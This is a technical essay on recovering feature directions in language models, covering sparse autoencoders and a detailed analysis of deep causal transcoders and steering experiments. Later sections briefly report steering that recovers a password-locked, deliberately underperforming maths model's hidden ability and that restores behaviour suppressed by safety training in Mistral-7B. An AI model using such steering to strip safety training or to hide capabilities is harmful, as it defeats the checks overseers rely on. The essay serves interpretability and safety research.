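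The method needs about m d^(p−1) samples, or about 4 × 10^12 for m = 64 features, p = 4 and d = 4,096. Oko and colleagues also prove a lower bound for correlational queries that corresponds to about m d^(p/2) samples, or 10^9 for the same values, so a correlational algorithm that needs fewer samples might exist.

A bigger problem is how wide the student must be when feature strengths are uneven. The first stage never removes a feature that a unit has already found, so units keep converging to the strong features. If κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, the number of units grows as m^(κ^(2/(p−2)) + 1/2). For m = 64 features with κ = 10 and p = 4, that is around 9 × 10^18 units. Ren and colleagues' later theorem avoids this growth but requires exactly orthogonal directions. Neither theorem covers nearly orthogonal features with very uneven strengths and a student of reasonable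 size, and both exclude superposition.

### Finding only the subspace

Recovering the subspace takes far fewer samples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers outputs of the form g(v_1 · x, …, v_r · x), where r is fixed and g is a polynomial that satisfies some further conditions. Since g doesn't have to be a sum of separate responses, it can absorb any rotation of the v_i within their span, so only the span can be recovered. The paper proves that a student can recover it and predict the output accurately with about d samples and d² time.

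Early in training, each unit behaves like power iteration on a matrix whose largest eigenvalues belong to directions in the subspace. Suppose two of these eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue from noise is 0.1. After four steps, the second direction has shrunk by a factor of 16 relative to the first, and the noise by a factor of at least 10,000. After 20 steps, the second direction has shrunk by a factor of about a million, and nearly all the units point along the first. First-layer training therefore has to stop after the noise has faded but before the weaker directions disappear.

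A fitted model can also reveal the subspace before it predicts well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fit a standard kernel regression, compute its gradient g at each training input, average the matrices g gᵀ and use the top r eigenvectors as a basis for the subspace. If the true function is a polynomial of degree 4 whose quadratic part involves every relevant direction, their method needs slightly more than d² samples to find the subspace, whereas kernel regression needs about d⁴ to predict accurately. The inputs in this theorem are random strings of 1 and −1, and r must stay fixed as d grows.

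### Recovering directions from activations

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations of one layer, so it estimates the directions along which that layer stores features rather than those that later layers respond to. For the rest of this section, v_i is a storage direction.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, model an activation vector as

x = h_1 v_1 + … + h_m v_m

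where the coefficients h_i are nonnegative and at most s of them are nonzero. In a sentence about a detective, for example, x might combine a feature for "muddy footprint" with one for "broken window". The task is to recover the v_i from many such vectors without knowing the coefficients.

Recovery is possible even when m is greater than d, provided that s stays bounded as m grows, features have substantial coefficients when they are present, inner products between different directions tend to zero, and features don't occur together too often. Let ρ be the largest fraction of one feature's appearances in which some particular other feature is also present. Chen and colleagues require ρ to be much smaller than 1/√m.

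A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Averaging the vectors that contain feature i gives a multiple of v_i plus a small amount of every other feature, each at most about ρ in size. If the other directions are unrelated, these m − 1 extra terms add up to a vector of length around ρ√m, which is small only if ρ is well below 1/√m. In simulations with 256 features, recovery collapsed as ρ approached 1/√256 = 1/16. For 8,192 features, the threshold is about 0.011. Features for "Paris" and "France" probably appear together in more than 1 percent of the text that mentions either, so this condition may be harder for a language model to meet than incoherence.

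### Why ordinary training can return wrong directions

Ordinary sparse autoencoders minimize reconstruction error while limiting how many units are active. The most common approaches add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) or keep only the K largest activations (TopK). Neither approach has a general guarantee of recovering the feature directions.

The L1 penalty can favour a wrong direction even without superposition. Suppose v_1 and v_2 are orthogonal, and the data consist of v_1, v_2 and v_1 + v_2. Two units with the true directions reconstruct v_1 + v_2 with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A third unit with direction (v_1 + v_2)/√2 can reconstruct it alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights can easily learn this solution, because the units for the true directions can switch off when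 both features are present. For instance, the unit ReLU((v_1 − v_2) · x) is 1 when v_1 appears alone and 0 when it appears with v_2. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the autoencoder has gained a false feature and no longer detects the two true ones when they appear together. If a spare unit is available, this solution lowers the penalty however rarely the two features appear together.

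The L1 penalty also shrinks activations. If the true coefficient is h and the training objective is (h − z)²/2 + λz, the best z is h − λ.

With TopK, the main difficulty is choosing K. The 2026 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues) tests TopK on synthetic data made from 128 features in 42 dimensions, where half the vectors contain 3 features and the other half 20. With K = 20, TopK found 98.4 percent of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With K = 50, it found only 23.4 percent at that threshold but 94.5 percent at 0.8, so most of the directions became less accurate but were not lost.

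### Controlling how often each unit is active

Chen and colleagues' method, bias adaptation, controls activity directly. Each unit computes φ(w · x + b), where φ is a function such as a ReLU, and uses the same vector w to reconstruct the input. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a target frequency for each unit, such as 5 percent of inputs.
2. Train the weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, leaving the biases fixed.
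3. Every 50 steps or so, check how often each unit was active. Lower b if the unit was active more often than its target, and raise b if it was almost never active.

A unit with a suitable frequency is active mostly on inputs that contain one feature, so its updates move it towards that feature. Since nobody knows the features' frequencies in advance, the practical version divides the units into groups with targets such as 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, down to very rare features. On the data with 128 features, it found all of them at a similarity of 0.9, but only 3.9 percent when the target frequencies were badly chosen.

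The theorem covers a simpler algorithm with one target frequency p and a fixed bias. It assumes random Gaussian features, a smooth version of the ReLU and outputs so small that the units don't affect one another. When all nonzero coefficients are equal, p has to be at least about 1/m and below an upper limit that depends on m, d and s. The number of units must be at least about

m / p^s

ignoring logarithmic factors and a small correction to the exponent. With high probability, every feature then has at least one unit that converges to it within a constant number of steps. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder. Older dictionary-learning algorithms also have recovery guarantees, including one that Spielman, Wang and Wright published in 2012.

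With s = 3, the upper limit on p is about m^(−2/3), as long as d isn't much smaller than m. The autoencoder therefore needs at least m³ units, or about 550 billion for 8,192 features. This many are needed because the units in the proof don't interact, so each feature needs a unit that happens to start unusually close to it. In practice units do interact, because once one unit reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from the remaining error, as in Ren and colleagues' students. Chen and colleagues found that far fewer units were then enough, although the proof doesn't cover this case. Their simulations with 256 features used only 2,048 units, while m³ would be 17 million.

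### Results on language models

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 units on activations from three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same sparsity, grouped bias adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than the L1 penalty.

An autoencoder of this type, trained on Gemma-2-2B, was compared with six other types on a standard benchmark and was best on four of nine measures. It explained 90.2 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 87.1 percent for the next best, and 97 percent of its units were active at least sometimes. On a test of whether removing units affects only the intended concept, it scored 0.184, well below the best score of 0.312. The true feature directions in Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so none of these measures can test whether the autoencoder recovered them.

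Comparing independent runs is more informative, because an algorithm that recovers every feature should find the same ones each time. Chen and colleagues trained six autoencoders on Qwen from different random starts. On average, only 0.37 percent of the units in one run (about 240 of 66,000) had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32 percent (about 210) for TopK. The L1 penalty was more consistent than either method by most of their criteria, though not for the most strongly activated units.

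The theorem allows many units to match no feature, so a low percentage alone wouldn't be a problem. But if each run had found every feature accurately, any two runs would share at least as many directions as there are features. Either this layer has only a few hundred features, which seems very unlikely, or the runs missed most of them.

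## Orthogonalized gradient iteration: the heuristic used on language models

A sparse autoencoder learns only from stored activations. A researcher who has access to the model can also add a vector to the activations at one layer and observe what changes at a later one. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, points out that sparse autoencoders don't model this effect and credits Mack and Turner with fitting shallow networks that do. Mack and Turner introduced these networks, called deep causal transcoders (DCTs), in December 2024. They recommend fitting DCTs with orthogonalized gradient iteration (OGI), which is modelled on Orth-ALS but has no recovery guarantee.

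### From a source layer to a target layer

The heuristic uses a source layer and a target layer about ten layers later, such as layers 10 and 20 of the 32-layer language model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. It adds a vector x to the activations at the source layer and measures the resulting change in the activations at the target layer. F(x) is this change averaged over all token positions in a few prompts. Each token has d = 4,096 activations per layer, so x and F(x) are both vectors of d numbers, and F(0) = 0.

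The developers' hypothesis is that much of F is a shallow network:

F(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) u_1 + … + σ_m(v_m · x) u_m + error(x)

The paper's example is a hypothetical circuit for refusing requests. One layer writes to a direction that means "the user is asking for harmful information". A few layers later, another component reads that direction, applies a nonlinear function and writes to a direction that means "refuse". The computation spans several layers but has the form of a single feature, with v_i as the first direction and u_i as the second. The error term covers whatever the model computes between the two layers that doesn't have this form.

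A stretch of ten layers includes more of these circuits than a single layer does. It should also filter out unimportant directions, because the effect of adding a random vector usually fades over the following layers. The hypothesis is that the effects of important features persist. But a much longer stretch would take more compute, the model might reuse directions for new purposes in later layers, and the error term would probably grow.

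Averaging over prompts preserves the shallow form as long as the prompts share the same directions v_i. Even if a feature responds to v_i · x differently in each prompt, its average response is still a function of v_i · x.

The directions don't have to be active in ordinary text. This matters for finding a hidden backdoor, for instance, because a sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't reward representing a feature that never appears in the training data.

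### Matching every derivative at zero

A DCT approximates F with m features that share one response function σ:

a_1 σ(w_1 · x) p_1 + … + a_m σ(w_m · x) p_m

Here w_i and p_i are unit vectors that estimate an input and an output direction, and a_i ≥ 0 is the estimated strength. The developers tried the responses t, t² and exp(t) − 1. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses DCTs as a baseline for steering models and chooses the exponential version because it works better in practice than the other two.

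Fitting this network by minimizing the squared error on random vectors x would take a huge number of samples in high dimensions. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has an inner product of about 1/64 with any given feature direction. For the response exp(t) − 1, the nonlinear part is only 0.8 percent as large as the linear part at t = 1/64, compared with 72 percent at t = 1, where x equals the feature direction. Random samples therefore provide almost no information beyond the Jacobian, which can't determine non-orthogonal directions.

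The developers instead match derivatives at x = 0. Let T_k be the array of all k-th derivatives of F there, so T_1 is the Jacobian and T_2 is the Hessian tensor. They also choose a scale R and fit F(Rx), so that a unit vector x represents an added vector of length R. By the chain rule, the k-th derivatives of F(Rx) are R^k T_k. If T̂_k is the corresponding array for the DCT, the objective is to minimize

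sum over k ≥ 1 of (1/k!) ‖R^k T_k − T̂_k‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

The response function σ determines which derivatives of F the DCT is fitted to. With σ(t) = t, every T̂_k except T̂_1 is zero, so the DCT is fitted only to the Jacobian. With σ(t) = t², only T̂_2 is nonzero, so fitting the DCT means decomposing the Hessian tensor. With σ(t) = exp(t) − 1, every derivative of σ at zero equals 1, so the DCT has to match all the derivatives of F with a single set of directions.

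### Importance minus similarity

No computer could store these arrays for large k, but expanding the square removes the need to. Start with the quadratic case. Absorb R and constant factors into the strengths, and write T_2(p, w, w) for the second derivative of p · F at zero along w. Then

‖T_2 − sum over i of a_i p_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i‖² = ‖T_2‖² − 2 (sum over i of a_i T_2(p_i, w_i, w_i)) + (sum over i and j of a_i a_j (p_i · p_j)(w_i · w_j)²)

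The first term doesn't depend on the estimates. Minimizing the rest is the same as maximizing

sum over i of a_i T_2(p_i, w_i, w_i) − ½ (sum over i and j of a_i a_j (p_i · p_j)(w_i · w_j)²)

The first sum, which the developers call causal importance, is large when moving along each w_i shifts the output strongly towards p_i. The second sum is a similarity penalty, which grows when two features have similar input directions and similar output directions.

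The exponential case has an expansion like this for every k. Adding them up with weights 1/k! produces two familiar series. The importance terms for feature i add up to the Taylor series of p_i · F(Rw_i), and the powers of w_i · w_j add up to exp(w_i · w_j) − 1. So the objective becomes

sum over i of a_i p_i · F(Rw_i) − ½ (sum over i and j of a_i a_j (p_i · p_j)(exp(w_i · w_j) − 1))

An infinite collection of derivatives has turned into one evaluation of F per feature. (The developers' printed formula leaves out a_i in the first sum and the terms with i = j in the second. The expansion gives both, and the algorithm's last step relies on them.)

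The developers state this equivalence as a theorem, which holds when R is within the radius of convergence of the Taylor series. That radius can be finite even for a smooth function. For example, the series of 1/√(1 + t²) diverges when t is greater than 1, and the normalization layers of a language model contain similar expressions.

The theorem shows that two objectives have the same solutions, but it doesn't show that a solution gives the true directions or that any algorithm finds it. If F is exactly a sum of features s_i (exp(v_i · x) − 1) u_i with distinct v_i, and R = 1, the true network is the only one with zero error, because exponentials with different exponents are linearly independent. If the real responses have another shape, or R is wrong, the best exponential fit may have directions that differ from the true ones.

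### The quadratic algorithm

For quadratic responses, the developers use a version of Orth-ALS. They had first tried ordinary ALS, which often collapsed to a few uninteresting directions, perhaps because a few strong factors dominated the rest. Their symmetric Orth-ALS works as follows:

1. Estimate starting directions from the SVD of the randomly projected Jacobian, with 32 rows.
2. Make the w_i orthogonal with a QR decomposition, as Orth-ALS does.
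3. Replace p_i with T_2(·, w_i, w_i) and w_i with T_2(p_i, w_i, ·), where the dot marks the index that remains. Rescale both to length one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then solve a linear least-squares problem for the strengths.

For the p_i update, automatic differentiation differentiates F twice along w_i. For the w_i update, it differentiates F once along w_i and then runs a backward pass from p_i. Each update returns a vector of d numbers.

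The full Orth-ALS algorithm keeps two separate estimates of each input direction because it is designed for tensors whose three vectors all differ. In a Hessian tensor, the two input vectors are equal. If their estimates start equal, they stay equal after every update, so the developers store only one. The developers know of no guarantee for this symmetric version.

A quadratic DCT can't determine the sign of v_i, so when the developers wanted 512 steering vectors, they learned 256 directions and added their negatives. An exponential response distinguishes the two signs.

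### OGI step by step

The update in symmetric Orth-ALS is the gradient of the importance term, rescaled to length one. It ignores the similarity penalty and relies on orthogonalization to keep the estimates apart. OGI does the same with the exponential importance term, p_i · F(Rw_i):

1. Start from the SVD of the projected Jacobian, as before.
2. Make the w_i orthogonal with a QR decomposition. Leave the p_i as they are.
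3. Compute the gradient of p_i · F(Rw_i) with respect to p_i, which is F(Rw_i), and with respect to w_i, which is R J(Rw_i)ᵀ p_i.
4. Replace p_i and w_i with these gradients, rescaled to length one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically about ten times.
6. Solve the linear system K a = b for the strengths, where K_ij = (p_i · p_j)(exp(w_i · w_j) − 1) and b_i = p_i · F(Rw_i).

Ordinary gradient ascent would add a small multiple of the gradient to w_i. Replacing w_i with the gradient is equivalent to taking an infinitely large step and then rescaling. At a maximum on the unit sphere, the gradient points along w_i, so the update leaves w_i unchanged. This does not show that nearby estimates move towards the maximum.

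OGI grew out of an earlier method that searched for a vector w that maximizes the length of F(Rw). The two are closely related because the maximum of p · F(Rw) over unit vectors p equals that length. The earlier method found one vector at a time, each perpendicular to the previous ones, and needed 100 to 1,000 optimization steps. It resembles the tensor power method with deflation, just as OGI resembles Orth-ALS.

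### How OGI departs from the algorithm with a proof

OGI differs in several ways from the version of Orth-ALS in Sharan and Valiant's theorem:

| | Orth-ALS as proved | OGI |
|---|---|---|
| What it works on | an exact, fully symmetric three-way tensor | values and gradients of F at distance R, including the error term |
| Starting estimates | random unit vectors | SVD of the projected Jacobian |
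| During the run | replaces unfinished estimates with new random ones | no replacement |
| Orthogonalization | all sets of estimates | input directions only |
| Update | multiplies the tensor by two estimates | gradient of p_i · F(Rw_i) |
| Strengths | multiplies the tensor by the three estimates | linear system that corrects for overlap |

Symmetric Orth-ALS makes the same changes except that it still multiplies a tensor by its estimates. The theorem doesn't cover that tensor either, because a Hessian tensor isn't fully symmetric.

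The change of starting point matters because the proof relies on a random start to give one feature a clear lead. Suppose two features have equal strengths and orthogonal output directions. The first right singular vector of the full Jacobian is then the normalized sum of v_1 and v_2, which has the same overlap with both. OGI preserves that tie at every step. The random projection breaks the tie, which is one reason to prefer it to the full SVD. But it supplies at most 32 directions, so if the DCT has 512 features, the other 480 starting directions contain no further information about the Jacobian.

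The developers did not orthogonalize the output directions because doing so made training less stable and the results less interesting. They suspect that many input directions lead to a smaller number of output directions. If so, forcing the output directions p_i apart would prevent a correct answer. But the output directions would then also violate the incoherence that the theorem for tensors with three sets of vectors would presumably require.

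Like Orth-ALS, OGI can't estimate more than d features at once. The developers accept this limit because a small set of prompts probably involves fewer than d important features.

### A planted network with orthogonal directions

The developers published a preliminary demonstration of recovery on synthetic data, but no analysis of when it should succeed. The following calculation is new and isn't one of their experiments. Let

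F(x) = s_1 (exp(v_1 · x) − 1) u_1 + … + s_m (exp(v_m · x) − 1) u_m

with positive strengths, orthogonal v_i and orthogonal u_i. Let t_i = v_i · w be the overlap of an estimate w with feature i, and suppose that p already points along F(Rw). (OGI computes both gradients before it changes either estimate, so its p is one step behind. This doesn't change the points at which it can settle.) Since F(Rw) contains u_i with coefficient s_i (exp(Rt_i) − 1), differentiating p · F(Rw) gives new overlaps proportional to

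s_i² exp(Rt_i) (exp(Rt_i) − 1)

When R is tiny, this is approximately s_i² R t_i. Each step then multiplies every overlap by s_i², up to a common factor, as power iteration on JᵀJ does. With the QR step, OGI becomes a standard way of computing the SVD of the Jacobian, so it has the same rotation ambiguity.

A larger R rewards the feature that w already matches best. Take two equally strong features with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.33:

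| R | Ratio after one step | Steps to get within 1 degree | How many times stronger a competing feature can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | about 37 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 5 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 2 | 11.3 |

The last column concerns stability. An estimate very close to v_1 stays there only if (s_j/s_1)² is less than exp(R)(exp(R) − 1)/R for every other feature j. Otherwise, any small overlap with the stronger feature grows until that feature dominates the estimate. As in Orth-ALS, orthogonalization may still allow the method to recover weak features.

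Small values of R are especially risky in a language model. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so x also reaches the target layer directly, and F(x) contains x itself. This part of F is linear and equally strong in every direction, and only the nonlinear parts can distinguish the features.

### When the directions overlap or the responses flatten out

For the earlier pair v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), now with exponential responses, equal strengths and orthogonal outputs, the true directions are the unique optimum of the derivative-matching objective at R = 1. But even if OGI's first estimate starts exactly at v_1, it moves to the direction halfway between the features, 26.6 degrees from both. The second estimate ends up 14 degrees from one of the features. OGI misses the optimum because its update leaves out the similarity penalty, and orthogonalization doesn't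 fully replace it.

At R = 3, the first estimate settles 5.7 degrees from v_1. If the perpendicular vector used for the second estimate has a positive overlap with v_2, the update brings it to within about 0.1 degrees of v_2. If the overlap is negative, the exponential barely responds, and OGI misses v_2 and returns a direction 11 degrees from v_1 on the far side. Trying both signs would fix this case.

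The shape of the response matters even when all directions are orthogonal. For a general response σ, the new overlap is proportional to s_i² σ(Rt_i) σ′(Rt_i). With a ReLU and no bias, this is s_i² R t_i for positive overlaps, so equally strong features do not separate at any R. With tanh, which flattens out, the update favours the feature with the smaller overlap. At R = 1, overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6 become nearly equal after one step, and the estimates converge to the normalized sum and difference of v_1 and v_2, each 45 degrees from both features. OGI therefore needs responses that grow faster than linearly over the range it explores. Some circuits in a language model may behave like this, for example if they switch on only above a threshold, but normalization layers counteract this by limiting the effect of long vectors.

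A related algorithm does have a recovery guarantee. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2014), in *Eigenvectors of Orthogonally Decomposable Functions*, study a scalar function f(x) = g_1(v_1 · x) + … + g_m(v_m · x) with orthogonal directions v_i. Their gradient iteration repeatedly replaces x with ∇f(x), rescaled to length one. They prove that it converges to one of the v_i, up to sign, from almost every starting point. Restarting perpendicular to the directions already found recovers the others. A version with occasional small random jumps tolerates any gradient error, random or not, up to a certain size.

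The theorem of Belkin and colleagues requires each g_i to be even or odd and |g_i(√t)| to be strictly convex with zero slope at t = 0. In effect, g_i has to grow faster than a square. The response exp(t) − 1 is neither even nor odd, and its linear part violates the other conditions. Belkin and colleagues also prove that the error in their setting eventually falls faster than by any constant factor per step, whereas OGI on the planted network with R = 1 and equal strengths reduces its error by a factor of about 4.7 per step.

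With a small modification, the theorem would cover the planted network. The modification takes half of q · (F(Rx) − F(−Rx)), where q is a fixed vector that isn't perpendicular to any u_i, and subtracts the linear part. The exponentials then become sinh(Rt) − Rt, which is odd and meets the other conditions. Gradient iteration on the resulting function would provably recover orthogonal directions, even with equal strengths. It would need two gradients per step instead of one and wouldn't help with directions that overlap.

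### Choosing the scale

On the planted network with orthogonal directions, a larger R is always better. In a language model, large vectors bring in high-order effects that are probably noisy, and the Taylor series may stop converging. The developers therefore look for a scale at which F is clearly nonlinear but not chaotic:

1. Draw several random unit vectors z.
2. For each one, compute the linear prediction R J(0)z.
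3. Let E(R) be the sum of ‖F(Rz) − R J(0)z‖² over all the vectors.
4. Find the R at which E(R) equals a chosen number λ.

This replaces the choice of R with the choice of λ, which helps only if one λ suits many models. The developers found that λ = 0.5 worked for several models of around 7 billion parameters when the layers were ten apart, and it gave similar results in a preliminary test on a 64-layer model. They describe the procedure as preliminary. For a version of Mistral-7B trained to resist jailbreaks, the procedure gave R = 0.21, which was too small for the resulting vectors to have a meaningful effect, so they kept the directions learned at that R and made the steering vectors four times as long.

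E(R) is a sum over random vectors, so it depends on how many are used. Where second derivatives dominate the error, doubling the number of vectors lowers R by about 16 percent. E(R) also depends on the typical size of the model's activations. Dividing E(R) by the total squared length of the linear predictions would remove both problems.

Random vectors may be a poor guide to the scale at which individual features become nonlinear. In the planted network with d = 4,096, the response at R = 1 is strongly nonlinear along a feature direction but still almost perfectly linear along a random vector. The developers assume that all important directions become nonlinear at roughly the same scale, but the calibration never tests those directions.

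### What it costs

Each OGI update for one feature takes a forward pass to compute F(Rw_i) and a backward pass for the gradient. Ten iterations with 512 features therefore take 5,120 backward passes, about 25 percent more than the 4,096 needed for a full Jacobian of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The QR decompositions add little computation. With a single prompt, fitting 512 features to a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 30 seconds on one Nvidia H100. For both OGI and the Jacobian, the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

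The quadratic algorithm is slower because it needs second derivatives. Differentiating twice in the forward direction roughly doubles the number of layers the computer has to process in sequence.

The choice of ten iterations is based on when the importance term levels off. On one prompt, its curve was erratic with 8 features, smoother with 64 and very smooth with 512. A flat curve shows that the estimates have stopped improving by OGI's own measure, but they can still be inaccurate. In the example with overlapping directions at R = 1, the curve would level off even though the first estimate is 26.6 degrees from both features.

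## How far the proofs cover a language model, and how to test a result

OGI can settle on wrong directions even when its own measure of progress looks good, so anyone who fits a DCT needs another reason to trust the resulting directions. A theorem would be the best reason, if the language model satisfied its assumptions. Steering experiments provide weaker evidence. Researchers can also test the algorithm directly on a planted network, where they choose the true directions.

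### The inner products

The published DCTs for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat have 512 features in 4,096 dimensions. For random directions, the Orth-ALS theorem of Sharan and Valiant works on the scale of d^(1/4), or 8 features. With 512 equally strong features, it needs every inner product to be far below 1/512², or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The inner product of a typical random pair in 4,096 dimensions is 4,096 times as large as that. Other theorems give these limits for 512 equally strong features:

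| Theorem | Largest inner product allowed |
|---|---|
| Orth-ALS (Sharan and Valiant) | far below 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Subspace power method, explicit bound (Kileel and colleagues) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain ALS (Hu and colleagues) | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Minimum angle (Liu) | anything below 1, but the cost grows as directions get closer |

The learned directions don't come close to meeting the first three limits. The developers picked out 240 input directions, all with much the same effect on the model, from a DCT fitted to eight prompts. The absolute inner products between these directions averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. c_max can't be smaller than the average, so it is at least 90,000 times the Orth-ALS limit.

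The condition number of the 240 directions is about 38, compared with about 1.6 for random ones. They are therefore linearly independent, and the developers conclude that they aren't concentrated in a much smaller subspace. But the directions still have a lot in common. The average and standard deviation imply that at least 17 percent of their total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with about 0.6 percent for random directions.

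If the true directions looked like this, the theorem that inspired OGI wouldn't apply, but recovery would still be possible in principle. The 240 features have linearly independent input directions, so simultaneous diagonalization would find them from an exact Hessian tensor as long as no two output directions were parallel.

### Learned overlaps are not true overlaps

The theorems are about the true directions, which are unknown. The learned directions are only indirect evidence about them because OGI can create overlap. For example, suppose two features have exactly orthogonal input directions, exponential responses and strengths of 3 and 1, and their output directions have an inner product of 0.5. With R = 1, OGI's first estimate settles 4 degrees from the stronger feature's input direction. If the second estimate initially has a positive inner product with the weaker feature's input direction,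 it settles 23 degrees from that direction because the update mixes in some of the stronger feature. The two learned directions then have an inner product of 0.45, although the true value is zero.

When the true directions do overlap, OGI's estimates can also overlap more than they should. In the earlier example, the true inner product is 0.6, but the estimates at R = 1 have an inner product of 0.76. Qwen's real features may therefore be closer to orthogonal than the learned ones. The 240 directions are also a selected group, and directions that share an effect are probably more alike than the rest of the 512.

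Still, only extreme distortion could turn inner products below 4 × 10⁻⁶ into an average of 0.36. Even random directions would fail the condition, and there is no reason to expect training to produce directions thousands of times closer to orthogonal than random ones.

### The error term

The Orth-ALS theorem also assumes that the tensor is exactly a sum of m factors. For a language model, the corresponding question is how large error(x) is compared with F(x). The developers' main results are steering scores, which don't measure how much of F the fitted network reproduces. Their calibration of R doesn't measure this either, because it sets the total amount of nonlinearity, including that of the error.

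Some of this error has a structure that no amount of averaging removes. A normalization layer, for example, rescales an activation vector a to a fixed length. If we add a small vector x at right angles to a, the result is approximately

(a + x)/‖a‖ − ‖x‖² a/(2‖a‖³)

The last term is nonlinear, but it depends only on the length of x. Since ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of x's coordinates along any set of perpendicular axes, we could write this term as thousands of equally strong features, using any such axes as their directions. The term therefore has no particular directions to recover, and a DCT with 512 features can't represent it.

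The guarantees from Hopkins and colleagues and from Liu allow for structured error, but only a tiny amount. Ten layers of a language model seem very unlikely to come close enough to a shallow network to meet either condition.

### Strengths and the number of features

Unequal feature strengths tighten the Orth-ALS condition further. If the strongest feature is 100 times as strong as the weakest, the limit on inner products falls from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁸. The developers didn't publish this ratio for their models, but they suspect it is large because plain ALS kept collapsing to a few directions. *Power Steering*, an online post about the singular vectors of Jacobians between layers, provides some support. In the models it covers, a handful of singular values stand out and the rest are nearly equal.

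The theorem also assumes the true number of features is known. The developers have a plausible reason for choosing fewer than d, but it doesn't explain why they chose 512 in particular.

OGI's importance curve is smoother with 512 features than with 8, but this is weaker support for a large m than it looks. The orthogonalization step goes through the estimates in order, so later estimates don't affect earlier ones. Given the same starting vectors, the first 8 estimates are identical in both runs. Extra features can therefore add new directions, but they can't make the earlier ones more accurate. The curve is probably smoother because it adds up more terms.

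### What the steering experiments found

No theorem covers the published runs, so the evidence for DCTs is experimental. The main experiment compared response functions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, using 521 instructions that the model normally refuses. The developers shuffled the instructions ten times. For each shuffle, they fitted DCTs to between 2 and 16 instructions, used 32 instructions to choose the best of 512 vectors, and tested that vector on 100 other instructions. The score measured how far the vector shifted the model from refusing towards complying.

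Exponential DCTs scored highest at every training size, followed by quadratic and then linear ones. The developers take this as evidence that features aren't orthogonal, since the linear method has to assume that they are. This is less convincing because the projected linear version also returns orthogonal input directions, yet it scored around 8, as did the exponential and quadratic versions. The linear version based on the full Jacobian scored around −6, and orthogonality alone can't explain why it did so badly.

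The developers also tested a mathematics model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, that other researchers had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3 percent of problems without the password and 65 percent with it. The developers fitted an exponential DCT to eight problems and used 32 more to choose the best vector. With that vector and no password, the model solved 23 of 100 new problems, which closes about a third of the gap. A gain this large is very unlikely to be luck, and the method had no access to the password. In a version of Mistral-7B with stronger safety training, the best vector restored suppressed behaviour on 62 percent of test prompts, compared with a published 6.2 percent for an earlier method.

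Independent results are more mixed. *Beyond Linear Steering* tests 256 DCT vectors on three models to give replies a certain tone or debating style. It compares them with contrastive vectors, which are the average difference between activations with and without the desired attribute. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and number of attributes, DCT vectors produced a larger shift than contrastive ones in eight, a smaller one in six and the same in one. The paper's own method, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier, matched or beat DCTs every time. However, these DCTs covered only the last five layers, whereas DCT's developers recommend about ten, starting much earlier.

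DCT vectors did much worse at removing attributes, scoring higher than contrastive vectors for only one of 16. The developers had seen something similar in Qwen, where removing individual DCT directions from the activations gave an average score of −2.39 and a best score of 5.94, while removing the average of all 240 directions gave 7.30. If each learned direction were the one the model normally uses for this behaviour, removing it should have had a large effect.

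### Why a good steering vector may not be a feature

A vector can steer a model well without being close to any v_i. In the two-feature example, the normalized sum of v_1 and v_2 has a larger effect than either true direction.

*Power Steering* suggests that this worry also applies in practice. The post compares the top singular vectors of a single Jacobian with vectors from the nonlinear search that preceded DCTs. The two methods steered Qwen3-14B about equally well on questions about whether it would accept correction or shutdown. In a smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one singular vector raised accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 6 to 90 percent by getting the model to work through the steps. The model could already multiply numbers when asked directly.

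A single Jacobian can't identify non-orthogonal features, so its singular vectors can be useful without recovering those features. Some of the useful vectors came from the part of the spectrum where the singular values are nearly equal, so their individual directions are close to arbitrary.

The choice of data can also change a steering vector's direction without changing its effect much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. If a behaviour has only one true direction, at most one of its vectors could be that direction.

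A model's behaviour alone doesn't identify a unique steering direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports tests on two models and five traits, in which adding a random perpendicular unit vector to a steering vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 standard deviations. For one trait, two vectors with an inner product of −0.54 also had nearly the same effect. I wouldn't put much weight on the second result, because two vectors that barely affect a trait will also look equivalent.

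### Hundreds of directions with one effect

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code, then searched for orthogonal vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later. They found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space that mostly made the model answer in code.

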